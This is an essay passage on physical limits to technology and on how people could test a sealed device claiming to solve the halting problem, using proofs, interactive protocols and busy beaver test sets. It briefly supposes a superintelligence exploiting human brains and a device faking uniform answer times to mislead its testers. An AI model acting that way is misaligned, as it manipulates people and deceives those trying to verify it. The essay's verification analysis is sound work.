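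Engineering trends are the weakest basis for a limit, and just as weak a basis for promises. Lloyd calls Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Nothing in physics guarantees that such a trend will continue or lets us predict when it will stop.

### How secure the laws are

The limits above are only as reliable as the physics behind them. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Sean Carroll (2021) argues that the physics of everyday life is unlikely to change. He calls the combination of general relativity and the standard model of particle physics the Core Theory. It is an effective field theory, meaning it describes nature up to some energy without depending on the details of what happens above it. Such a theory has a built-in range in which it should apply. Once physicists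 have tested it in that range, Carroll argues, we can expect it to remain accurate there whatever they discover elsewhere.

The argument also covers particles and forces that nobody has discovered. In quantum field theory, if an unknown particle can interact with electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create it. The stronger the interaction, the more often the particle will appear. Physicists have searched the debris of enormous numbers of collisions, so any particle they have missed must be very heavy, interact very weakly with ordinary matter, or be too short-lived to have much effect.

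A heavy particle can carry a force only a short way. One with the mass of the Higgs boson would carry it about 10^−18 metres, a thousandth of the width of a proton, so the force couldn't act between neighbouring atoms. A light particle could carry a force much further, but experiments with sensitive balances would have detected such a force between everyday objects unless it was weaker than gravity. If Carroll is right, any future machine that works at everyday energies will have to use the particles and forces we already know.

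The argument assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework in this range, and Carroll accepts that he can't prove this. He asks anyone who disagrees to say exactly how the equations should change. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticises his earlier statement that a non-physical mind acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". Much of physics would survive the existence of such a mind, including the theorem that relates a particle's spin to the way identical particles behave together. The criticism of Carroll's wording is fair, but the equations would still need an addition to describe a mind that pushed on atoms in the brain, and no experiment has found evidence of one.

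Carroll's argument leaves a more important gap for claims about future minds, whose machines might not operate at everyday energies. Physicists expect quantum theory and general relativity to need a common replacement near the Planck energy, about 2 × 10^9 joules. That is roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol, concentrated in one particle, and about 10^15 times the energy of a proton in the most powerful collider. The argument doesn't cover machines that operate at that energy or deep inside black holes, but it also doesn't show that such machines would do anything useful.

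Physicists can also know the equations without knowing everything that follows from them. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered ceramics that carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than most physicists thought possible. The equations for electrons and nuclei were already about sixty years old, but nobody had used them to predict this. One reason is that exact calculations quickly become impossible. To describe the quantum state of 30 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction, an ordinary computer would have to store 10^90 numbers. Physicists rely on approximations and experiments, and a superintelligence would have to do the same, though it might be much better at both.

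The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out a difficulty with any claim that everything obeys physics. If "physics" means today's theories, the claim is probably false, because they are incomplete. If it means the final theories, nobody knows what the claim rules out. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* proposes using Lloyd's finite limits as constraints on physics as a whole. But Lloyd calculated them from today's theories, so a new theory could change them. Restricting the claim to the range in which physicists have tested their theories is safer, and the definition of known physics used here does this.

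### What earlier revolutions changed

People who expect super-physical technology often point out that physicists have had to give up theories before, as when Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's ideas of space and time. But for a clock on an airliner, the correction due to its speed is only about 3 parts in 10^13, and engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges. Where Newton's theory did fail a test, astronomers had noticed the discrepancy long before Einstein explained it. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century, or about one hundredth of a degree, more than Newton's theory predicts.

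Some physical limits still hold even though physicists have rejected the theory first used to derive them. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. He thought of heat as a fluid that flowed through the engine. Physicists later abandoned that theory but kept the limit, now written as 1 − *T*\_cold/*T*\_hot.

Physicists have been wrong about laws they believed but hadn't tested. Until the 1950s, most assumed that the laws of nature treat a process and its mirror image alike. In 1956, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then did the experiment and found that the assumption was false for that force. The results of earlier tests, which involved other forces, still held.

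Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example for those who distrust physical limits. In 1862, he calculated how long gravity could have kept the Sun shining and concluded that it had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years. The Sun is actually about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin was right that energy is conserved, but he didn't know about nuclear fusion. He did add that his conclusion would fail if there were sources of energy nobody knew of. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram computer is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because it counts all the energy in the computer's mass, whatever process might release it.

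### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

To explain why we can't predict what a superintelligence would do, Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, with enough detail for people to build it. The builders would still be surprised when cold air came out, because the machine relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that they don't know.

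An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets it lose that heat outdoors. When the gas expands, it becomes colder than the room and absorbs heat from it. People could build an air conditioner from instructions without understanding why expansion cools the gas. In the same way, we might inspect every part of a superintelligence's design and not foresee what it does.

But the machine doesn't break any law that its builders had tested. They knew that a hot object left alone cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and that remains true. An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to the warmer air outside only because something drives it. With the room at 22°C and the outside air at 35°C, even a perfect air conditioner can remove at most about 23 joules of heat for each joule of work. Household machines typically remove three to five. A superintelligence could design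 a much better air conditioner, but not one a hundred times better at the same temperatures.

The example is more convincing if we take the unknown "law" to be a consequence of known physics that nobody has worked out. Similarly, the relation between temperature and pressure follows from the motion of molecules. There may be many more such regularities to discover in materials, cells and brains. Yudkowsky himself suggests that a superintelligence could exploit the human brain, which we understand poorly. So even if Carroll is right about every particle and force, we can't make ourselves safe by preparing only for the technologies we know of.

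Our physics could look as primitive to future minds as eleventh-century physics looks to us. But unlike eleventh-century scholars, we have a theory of matter that makes precise predictions over a measured range, and it has passed its tests to many decimal places. New physics is most likely to appear outside that range, where Carroll's argument doesn't apply. So the air conditioner gives us good reason to expect unforeseen uses of nature, but no reason to expect a well-tested law to fail.

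### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a method he calls exploratory engineering for drawing reliable conclusions about technology that nobody can build yet. A designer describes a machine based only on well-understood physics, with large safety margins wherever the details are uncertain, then calculates its minimum performance. This gives a lower bound on what future technology can achieve. Drexler doesn't predict that anyone will build that particular machine, since later engineers will probably find a better one.

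Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* includes a computer made of tiny rods that slide and block one another. Sandberg reports that its switches would take about a nanosecond. The rods can't respond faster than sound travels through them, which in diamond is about 17 kilometres per second. Electronic parts of that size could probably switch much faster, but Drexler chose rods because their behaviour is easier to calculate, which matters more than speed if he only wants to show that very small computers are possible.

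Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had reasoned in a similar way about space travel. In 1903, he published the equation for the speed a rocket gains,

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*\_0/*m*\_1),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust and *m*\_0 and *m*\_1 are the rocket's masses before and after burning its fuel. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4, including losses to gravity and air, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does when the fuel runs out. That is difficult but not absurd. Nobody could build such an engine in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957.

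The method's safety margins protect only against problems the designer has thought of, and a design for a finished machine doesn't show how to make it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly with Drexler in the early 2000s about whether machines could place atoms as precisely as Drexler's designs require. More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, nobody has built the rod computer. On the scale used earlier, Drexler's calculations are evidence that the computer is allowed by known physics, but they don't show that it is buildable.

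Sandberg also uses known physics to find upper bounds. A solid ball of diamond with a radius over about 9,760 kilometres would collapse under its own weight. A signal would need at least 65 milliseconds to cross a computer of that size. In that time, each of Drexler's switches could operate 65 million times. A mind that filled the computer would have to do most of its thinking in separate regions and combine the results slowly.

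Nobody can yet do exploratory engineering for a hypercomputer, because every design proposed so far needs something that well-understood physics doesn't provide.

### Rutherford and the EmDrive

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power is probably the most famous mistaken dismissal of a technology, but he had good evidence for part of what he said. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released many times the energy of the proton that caused it, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right that this was a hopeless source of power, but he wrongly treated the failure of one method as a limit on every method. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, and in December 1942 a team led by Enrico Fermi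 started the first reactor.

The EmDrive is an example of the opposite mistake. Around 2000, the engineer Roger Shawyer proposed a thruster that would bounce microwaves around inside a closed metal cone. Nothing would leave the cone, so any thrust would violate conservation of momentum. In 2016, a NASA team reported a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times what the same power would produce as a beam of light. If that thrust stayed constant, a craft moving faster than about 830 kilometres per second would gain energy faster than the thruster used it. In 2021, researchers in Dresden reported that they had reproduced the apparent thrust and traced it to heating of the apparatus, which slightly shifted the balance used to measure thrust. The apparent thrust disappeared when they corrected for this.

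Atomic power broke no well-tested law of physics, but the EmDrive could work only if one were false. The only evidence for the EmDrive was a tiny force close to the limit of what the equipment could measure. Anyone who checked both claims against the physics of their day would have had reason to keep an open mind about atomic power and to doubt the EmDrive.

We can't tell from lists of famous wrong predictions how often dismissals are wrong, because people remember Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power, and forget the sceptics who were right. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them, and none has worked.

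## Testing a machine said to solve the unsolvable

Hypercomputers would be harder to test than perpetual motion machines. A perpetual motion machine visibly fails when it runs down, but a device that answers mathematical questions could give wrong answers for years before anybody noticed.

Martin Davis, who later called hypercomputation a myth, asked in a 1958 textbook how we could ever rule out the possibility that someone, perhaps a visitor from another planet, will hand us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Leitsch and colleagues took up his question in 2007. They point out that anyone can read an ordinary computer's program and try to prove that it works for every input. The visitor's device might come with no explanation we could follow, as if someone had shown a digital clock to Laplace, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If we treat the device as sealed, we can study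 only its inputs, its outputs and how long it takes.

### Checking answers by running the program

Suppose the visitors say the device is a halting oracle. We give it a program, and it returns "stops" or "never stops". We could make the obvious check by running the program ourselves, but this works differently for the two answers.

| The device's answer | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
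|---|---|---|
| "Stops" | The run eventually confirms it | The run never reveals the mistake |
| "Never stops" | The run never confirms it | The run eventually reveals the mistake |

A worthless device could therefore answer "stops" every time, and no run would prove it wrong. Follow-up questions can help us check its answer. From any program P, we can make a new program that runs P for at most *m* steps, stops if P has stopped by then, and otherwise loops for ever. We ask about this new program for *m* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the device answers "stops", then repeatedly halve the remaining range to find the smallest *m* that gets that answer. For a program that stops after 47,176,870 steps, this takes about 50 questions. We then run P for that many steps to see whether the device was right.

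We can also check a device's answers for contradictions without knowing the correct ones. Leitsch and colleagues suggest problems that compare the solutions of several others. For example, a program that runs A and B side by side and stops once both have stopped should get the answer "stops" only if A and B each get that answer. But a device can be consistent and still wrong, since it might wrongly say that a program stops and then place the stopping point after every step we ask about.

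Even a perfect test record wouldn't prove that a machine can solve the unsolvable, because an ordinary program with the answers built in would have done equally well. Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, reduces the difficulty to the problem of induction, which is how observations can justify a claim about cases nobody has observed. All of physics faces this problem. Nobody has measured the energy in every process, yet we rely on the law that energy is conserved, so it would be unfair to reject a hypercomputer merely because our tests are finite. But with a sealed device, there is always a less surprising explanation, which is that it contains a very good ordinary program.

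Claims about speed are also hard to test. Suppose the visitors say only that their device solves some hard but computable problem in polynomial time. We can time it on any number of inputs, but an exponential such as 1.02^*n* is smaller than *n*³ for every *n* from 2 to about 1,050, so we might not be able to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth using timings in that range. Leitsch and colleagues say that we would need some information about the polynomial, such as its highest power. We would also have to choose the inputs carefully, because random ones test only average cases.

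### Why proofs can't cover every answer

Leitsch and colleagues prove that we can't, in general, test the device by having it print a proof with each answer and checking the proofs instead, because nobody can calculate in advance how long the proofs might be.

Take a proof system with finitely many axioms and rules, written in a finite alphabet, that can prove "this program stops" for exactly those programs that do stop. Suppose there were a computable function *g* such that every stopping program of length *n* had a proof of at most *g*(*n*) symbols. We could then decide whether any program stops:

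1. Measure the program's length *n* and calculate *g*(*n*).
2. Write out every possible proof of up to *g*(*n*) symbols. There are finitely many, because the alphabet is finite.
3. If one of them proves that the program stops, answer "stops". If none does, answer "never stops".

No computable function *g* of a program's length can bound the length of the shortest proof that the program stops, because such a bound would solve the halting problem. However fast *g* grows, some programs that stop have only proofs longer than *g* allows. The same argument applies to any undecidable problem whose "yes" cases have proofs, so none of these problems has proofs that are always short enough to check in polynomial time.

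The answer "never stops" is harder to check, because no reliable proof system can prove it for every program that runs for ever. If one could, we could run a program while searching for a proof that it never stops. Eventually either the program would stop or the proof would turn up, and we would again have solved the halting problem. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that the device could verify all its "never stops" answers only by using something other than proofs that a computer can check.

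*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that causes this problem. It has 748 internal states and searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove from ZF that it never stops. The visitors' device might be right about this machine, but mathematicians using only ZF could never confirm it.

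### How a weak checker can test a stronger solver

Some problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. If a device factors a 1,000-digit number, we can check the result by multiplying the factors together. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly, and the hardest problems in it are called NP-complete. Svozil conjectured that NP-completeness marks the limit of what we can verify about a machine said to solve the unsolvable.

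We can go further if we are allowed to ask the device questions. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling its points. A device that says two graphs are isomorphic can show us the relabelling. If it says they aren't, we seem to have to rule out every relabelling, and for graphs with 100 points there are about 9 × 10^157. Leitsch and colleagues describe a quicker way:

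1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Relabel its points at random and show the result to the device.
3. Ask which graph it came from.
4. Repeat for *N* rounds, with a new toss and a new relabelling each time.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough device can always tell which one we used. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the device can only guess. The chance that it guesses correctly in all *N* rounds is 2^−*N*, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. The result of each coin flip has to stay secret, because a device that could see it would pass whether or not the graphs were different.

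Around 1990, computer scientists proved that this kind of questioning can verify "yes" answers for exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a solver of unlimited power can prove a "yes" answer to a checker that tosses coins and has only polynomial time. Most researchers think PSPACE is much larger than NP. If they are right, Svozil's boundary is too strict.

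The proof turns a long calculation into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If a dishonest solver supplies a false polynomial of degree 100, and the checker picks one of a billion points at random, the chance that the false polynomial has the right value there is at most one in ten million. The checker can't calculate the right value directly, so it asks the solver to justify the value with a simpler polynomial. It repeats this process until the claim is simple enough to check without the solver's help.

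However, a single solver can't take us beyond what is computable. With enough time, an ordinary computer could work through every possible exchange between solver and checker and calculate how often the best solver would succeed, so a Turing machine can decide any problem in IP.

### Two provers who cannot communicate

A checker can separately question two solvers, called provers, as detectives do with suspects, so that neither can adjust its answers to fit the other's. The provers may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

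*MIP* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two provers claim they can divide the points of a huge graph into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run from one group to the other. The checker picks a line at random, then separately picks one of its ends at random for each prover and asks which group that point belongs to. The answers must match if both provers get the same point and differ if they get opposite ends. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If no division puts more than 60% of the lines between the groups, provers without quantum help can pass at most 90% of the time, because neither knows which point the other was given. By repeating the test, the checker can tell the two cases apart while looking at only a tiny part of the graph.

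Every problem that two such provers can handle is still computable. If they share entangled particles, however, their measured results can match more closely than any plan made in advance would allow. In one well-known game, entanglement raises the best chance of winning from 75% to about 85%. This can help provers cheat, but it also helps the checker, who can use such games to test whether the provers have a particular entangled state and are measuring it as instructed, and can then set them much harder tasks.

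The result is the theorem MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of problems for which entangled provers can convince a checker limited to polynomial time that the answer is "yes". *The Connes Embedding Problem* (Goldbring, 2021) explains that RE contains the problems for which a program left running would eventually list every "yes" case but might never identify the "no" cases. RE includes the halting problem. From the text of any program, the checker can quickly construct a game in which each prover receives one question and gives one answer. The provers have a strategy that always wins if the program stops, but no strategy wins with a probability above one half if it never stops. In that case, they would win 20 games in a row less than once in a million attempts. Ji and colleagues have since formalised the main theorem in Lean.

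The proof uses a numbered series of games. In game *n*, the checker runs the program for *n* steps, and the provers win at once if the program stops. Otherwise they play a compressed version of game 2^*n*, which takes the checker exponentially less work than the original. If the provers can always win the original, they can always win the compressed version, and if they can win the original at most half the time, the same limit applies to the compressed version. The checker saves work partly by making the provers generate their own questions from measurements on their particles.

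If the program stops after *T* steps, the provers can win every game from number *T* onwards, and the chain of compressions lets them win game 1 too. If the program never stops, no finite amount of entanglement lets them win game 1 with probability above one half, because the amount they would need grows without limit along the chain.

#### What the theorem adds

The proofs in the 2007 paper could be of unlimited length. In the game, the checker's work depends only on the length of the program, even if the program runs for longer than any computer could. This is consistent with the proof-length theorem, which is about written proofs that a computer can search through one by one. The game uses an entangled state instead of a long proof, and no computable function limits how large that state must be. For some short programs that stop, the provers would need more entangled particles than the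 observable universe has atoms.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to certify that a program never stops. If the program runs for ever, the provers lose at least half their games, but they might also lose because they are playing badly.

It also doesn't show that hypercomputers exist, or even that provers that win are hypercomputers. If a program stops, an ordinary computer can discover this by running it, then search for a winning strategy. Two ordinary computers with unlimited time and enough entangled particles could therefore win every game in which the program stops. We would also need two devices from the visitors, and a way to stop the devices signalling to each other. We could put them 300,000 kilometres apart and allow each less than a second to reply.

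In *MIP^co = coRE*, Lin (2025) proves a mirror image of the theorem, in which provers can convince a checker that a program never stops. The result relies on a different mathematical model of entanglement. Each prover usually has a separate set of particles, but in this model both provers measure one shared system, and the only condition is that the order of their measurements makes no difference.

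The two models give the same results for finite systems, so the extra power has to come from infinite systems. Finite systems can't be enough to certify every program that runs forever. If they were, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by searching through all the finite strategies. In principle, physicists could use a game to test whether nature allows results that only the second model permits. But Lin notes that the question and answer sets in the known game each have on the order of 10^20 elements, which makes the experiment impractical.

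### A practical test set

We can still test a single sealed device on questions whose answers we know. Leitsch and colleagues recommend a finite set of questions that includes both kinds of answer, preferably with a proof for each.

The best source of questions is the search for "busy beavers", the record-setting machines behind the shift function. To show that no five-state machine with two symbols stops after more than 47,176,870 steps, Blanchard and colleagues had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The proof assistant Coq checked every argument, and they published the full list. Earlier answers were less reliable. For the four-state record, published in 1983, Allen Brady settled the last few machines by reading "voluminous printouts" until he was satisfied that none would stop. Coq has since confirmed his result.

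A small test set might include these four machines:

| Machine | Right answer | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Five-state record holder | Stops | Anyone can run it to the end on a laptop |
| Skelet #1, another five-state machine | Never stops | It behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself |
| Six-state record holder | Stops | No computer could run it to the end, but its discoverers proved that it stops |
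| 744-state search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis | Never stops | The answer was unknown until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the hypothesis in Lean |

A device that ran each program for a long time and then answered "never stops" if it was still running would be wrong about the six-state machine. One that answered "stops" for any program that hadn't yet started to repeat itself would be wrong about Skelet #1.

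But an ordinary computer can get all four right, because people have already published the answers. The same is true of the whole five-state list, which would fit into 23 megabytes at one bit per machine. Even without the list, Coq can work through the entire proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

#### Finding questions the device can't have prepared for

To rule out a stored list of answers, we could test the device on Turing machines chosen at random from a set too large to store. A Turing machine with 20 states and two symbols has about 2 × 10^76 possible tables. If the Bekenstein bound is right, no device of ordinary size could store a separate answer for each.

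A device could get round this, though very slowly, by storing only the number of those machines that stop, which takes 254 bits. It could then run them all side by side until that many had stopped, which would show that the rest never will. But the slowest machine that stops takes far longer than the age of the universe, so a prompt answer would rule this method out.

A worse weakness of random questions is that most of them are easy. General-purpose programs settled all but 13 of the 181 million five-state machines, and those 13 needed individual proofs. A random sample of a thousand machines would almost certainly include none of the 13, so a device running the same programs would answer every question correctly. We therefore need hard questions, but so few have known answers that the device could have stored them all.

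We can avoid this by using machines that nobody has yet proved will stop or run forever. We would record the device's answers and wait for mathematicians to settle each case. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online community that solved the five-state case, listed 608 undecided six-state machines on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. Such lists are shrinking quickly enough to make the wait worthwhile. In October 2026, bbchallenge recorded a proof that one previously undecided machine, with two states and five symbols, stops after about 10^198 steps. In November, a contributor confirmed proofs about 22 more machines that people had solved with AI. The community had already proved the five-state record, although Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would.

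Some of these questions would tell us more than others. A six-state machine called Antihydra follows a sequence that starts at 8. If a number *x* in the sequence is even, the next is 3*x*/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2. The machine stops only if odd numbers ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up like fair coin tosses, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000, as Blanchard and colleagues report. The answer "never stops" would tell us almost nothing about the device, because everyone already expects it. A better question is whether another six-state machine stops, one that bbchallenge gives a two-in-five chance of stopping. The device would have to answer many questions as uncertain as that one correctly before we could rule out lucky guesses.

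### What passing and failing would show

If the visitors had claimed that the device never makes mistakes, a single wrong answer would show that it isn't a halting oracle. If they had said that it makes random mistakes one time in ten, we could repeat each question and take the most common answer. Both sides would need to agree on a deadline beforehand, because without one a missing answer would never count as a failure. Even a clear failure would count only against this device, since somebody might still build a better one.

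If the device passed, including on hundreds of machines that mathematicians settled only later, we would know that it had been much better at these problems than we were, but not that it was a hypercomputer. An extremely good ordinary theorem-prover could have found the same answers, and people already use AI to settle some of these machines.

Leitsch and colleagues suggest timing the device's answers. An ordinary theorem-prover usually needs more time for statements with longer proofs, so it would be striking if the device answered every question equally quickly. They say equal answer times would indicate a different kind of behaviour but would not verify that the device is a hypercomputer. The evidence could also mislead, because a fast ordinary computer could delay its easy answers until they took as long as its hard ones.

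How much passing the test should raise our confidence also depends on how likely we thought the claim was beforehand. The best way to strengthen the case would be to open the device and find out how it works. If it relied on a physical process, and a well-tested theory predicted that this process gives the right answer for every program, we would have a reason to trust the answers we could never check.

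## Judging claims that human minds or the universe already exceed computation

Some philosophers and physicists think human mathematicians already do things that no Turing machine can. If so, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false and no ordinary computer will ever fully match a human mind. Other physicists make a similar claim about the universe and conclude that it can't be a computer simulation. Arguments for both claims usually start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems.

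### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof in it. For every such system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

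In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains his reasoning. A machine that prints truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system. The machine can't print that system's Gödel sentence, but a person can see that it is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

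Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989 and a more elaborate one in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. The later version, as Chalmers reconstructed it, has six steps:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
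4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But F′ contains all my reasoning and the supposition I started from, so it can prove whatever I have just proved.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Most critics reject the premise that a person can know their own reasoning is sound. A program can do nearly everything else in the argument. For example, it can prove "If this system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true". *Hyperminds*, a book chapter on such arguments, credits this point to the logician Panu Raatikainen. To go further than the program, a person must assert that the Gödel sentence is true without the "if", which requires knowing that the system is consistent.

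Such knowledge is hard to get, because Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. If human reasoning amounts to a formal system, we can't prove our own consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas published, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces the doubt about human soundness back to Turing.

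Mathematicians have also been confidently wrong. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had published as basic laws. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it.

Lucas answered that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine could prove anything. But a contradiction may go unnoticed, as Frege's did, and then nobody uses it to prove absurdities. Lucas also pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved arithmetic consistent by reasoning from outside it. That proof relies on further assumptions, which must also be consistent, and it is hard to see how people could step outside all of their own reasoning. Lucas's last defence was that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think,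 but even if we do, the assumption could be false.

Penrose distinguished ordinary slips, which mathematicians correct, from results they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. Frege's axioms illustrate the difficulty, since they once seemed beyond doubt but turned out to contain a contradiction. Chalmers went further and argued that believing I know I am sound leads to a contradiction even without supposing that I am a machine. If he is right, the contradiction in step 6 is a reason to drop step 2, and we can keep the supposition that I am a machine.

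Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion from the argument that we might be machines whose program is too complicated for us to understand, so that we could never write down our own Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley showed that people have similar blind spots. Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but that doesn't make Lucas a different kind of being from everyone else.

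*Provability of Consistency* (2026) also disputes the argument, claiming that machines can verify their own consistency. The paper argues that the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than necessary. A system needs only a method for showing that any given proof doesn't end in a contradiction, and standard arithmetic can prove that such a method always works. But an inconsistent system could also prove this about itself, since it can prove anything. The result narrows the gap that Lucas saw between people and machines, but it gives neither an independent reason to trust their own reasoning.

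Gödel stated in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He seems to have preferred the first possibility, but his theorems don't prove either one. Martin Davis firmly believed that minds are machines, yet he wrote that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion" (quoted in *Martin Davis*, 2025).

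### Bringsjord's busy beaver argument

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, tried to make the case with a function. Let Σ(*n*) be the largest number of 1s that any *n*-state Turing machine leaves on its tape if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. No program can compute Σ for every *n*. *Hyperminds* sets out the argument, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Some people have determined Σ(1) to Σ(6).
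2. For any limit on the complexity of a Turing machine, there is an *n* from which point on no machine within the limit can determine Σ.
3. Anyone who can determine Σ(*n*) can determine Σ(*n* + 1).
4. If people were Turing machines of limited complexity, they would fail from some *n* onwards, but by step 3 they never fail. So people are not such machines.

The values in step 1 are for a simpler kind of Turing machine that either writes or moves at each step. Nobody has determined the six-state value for the standard kind.

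Step 3 is the weak premise, because anyone who accepts it together with step 1 has already accepted what the argument is supposed to prove, that people can compute every value of an uncomputable function. Experience doesn't support step 3 either. Mathematicians needed about fifty years to get from the four-state record to a proof of the five-state record, and hundreds of six-state machines are still undecided.

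The premise also requires people to keep discovering new axioms. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle the busy beaver value for 7,910 states, counted in steps, provided that a slightly stronger theory is consistent. Later work has brought the number of states below 750, and *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports a conjecture by Scott Aaronson that it may be as low as 20. Similar limits apply to Σ. To keep getting past these limits, people would need ever stronger axioms and would need to know each time that the new ones were sound. Bringsjord's argument therefore depends on the same kind of self-knowledge as Penrose's.

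Bringsjord and his colleagues replied that they don't think people can solve every problem, only that if humanity gets to *n*, it can get to *n* + 1. This repeats the premise without supporting it. But they were cautious about the result, calling the argument "formidable, not conclusive" in the abstract of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2005).

Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, offered numerical evidence for step 3. He wrote a program that looked for patterns on the tapes of five-state machines and then built proofs that the machines never stop. It settled 1,468,620 (88%) of the 1,676,482 machines that simpler methods had left undecided. Hertel called this a tiny step towards confirming Bringsjord's argument. But because an ordinary program found the proofs, the result is better evidence of what computers can do than it is for Bringsjord's argument.

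Gödel suggested how a mind might surpass every machine. He granted that a mind has finitely many distinguishable states at each stage of its development, but saw no reason why the number shouldn't grow without limit. The Bekenstein bound would be a reason, since it limits a 1.4-kilogram brain inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres to about 4 × 10^42 bits. People can extend their memory with paper and computers, but a Turing machine can also use as much tape as it needs.

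### Penrose and Hameroff's physical proposal

If mathematicians do something uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must make it possible. Penrose looked for one in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition of two places. When someone measures its position, the superposition collapses to one place, apparently at random. Penrose thinks that gravity causes collapse even without a measurement, because the two arrangements of mass would curve spacetime differently. The physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula for the time this takes:

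τ = ħ/*E*, where *E* = (*G*/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**)/|**r** − **r′**| d³*r* d³*r*′.

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and δρ is the difference in mass density between the two arrangements. The more mass differs in position between them, the larger *E* is and the sooner the superposition collapses. If we treat water's density as uniform, a superposition of a droplet two thousandths of a millimetre across in two well-separated places would collapse in about 0.07 seconds. For a droplet ten times as wide, collapse would take less than a millionth of a second.

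Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. For conscious events to occur 40 times a second, each superposition would have to last about 25 milliseconds, which by the formula requires an energy *E* of about 4 × 10^−33 joules. Hameroff and Penrose estimated in 1996 that this would involve about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules.

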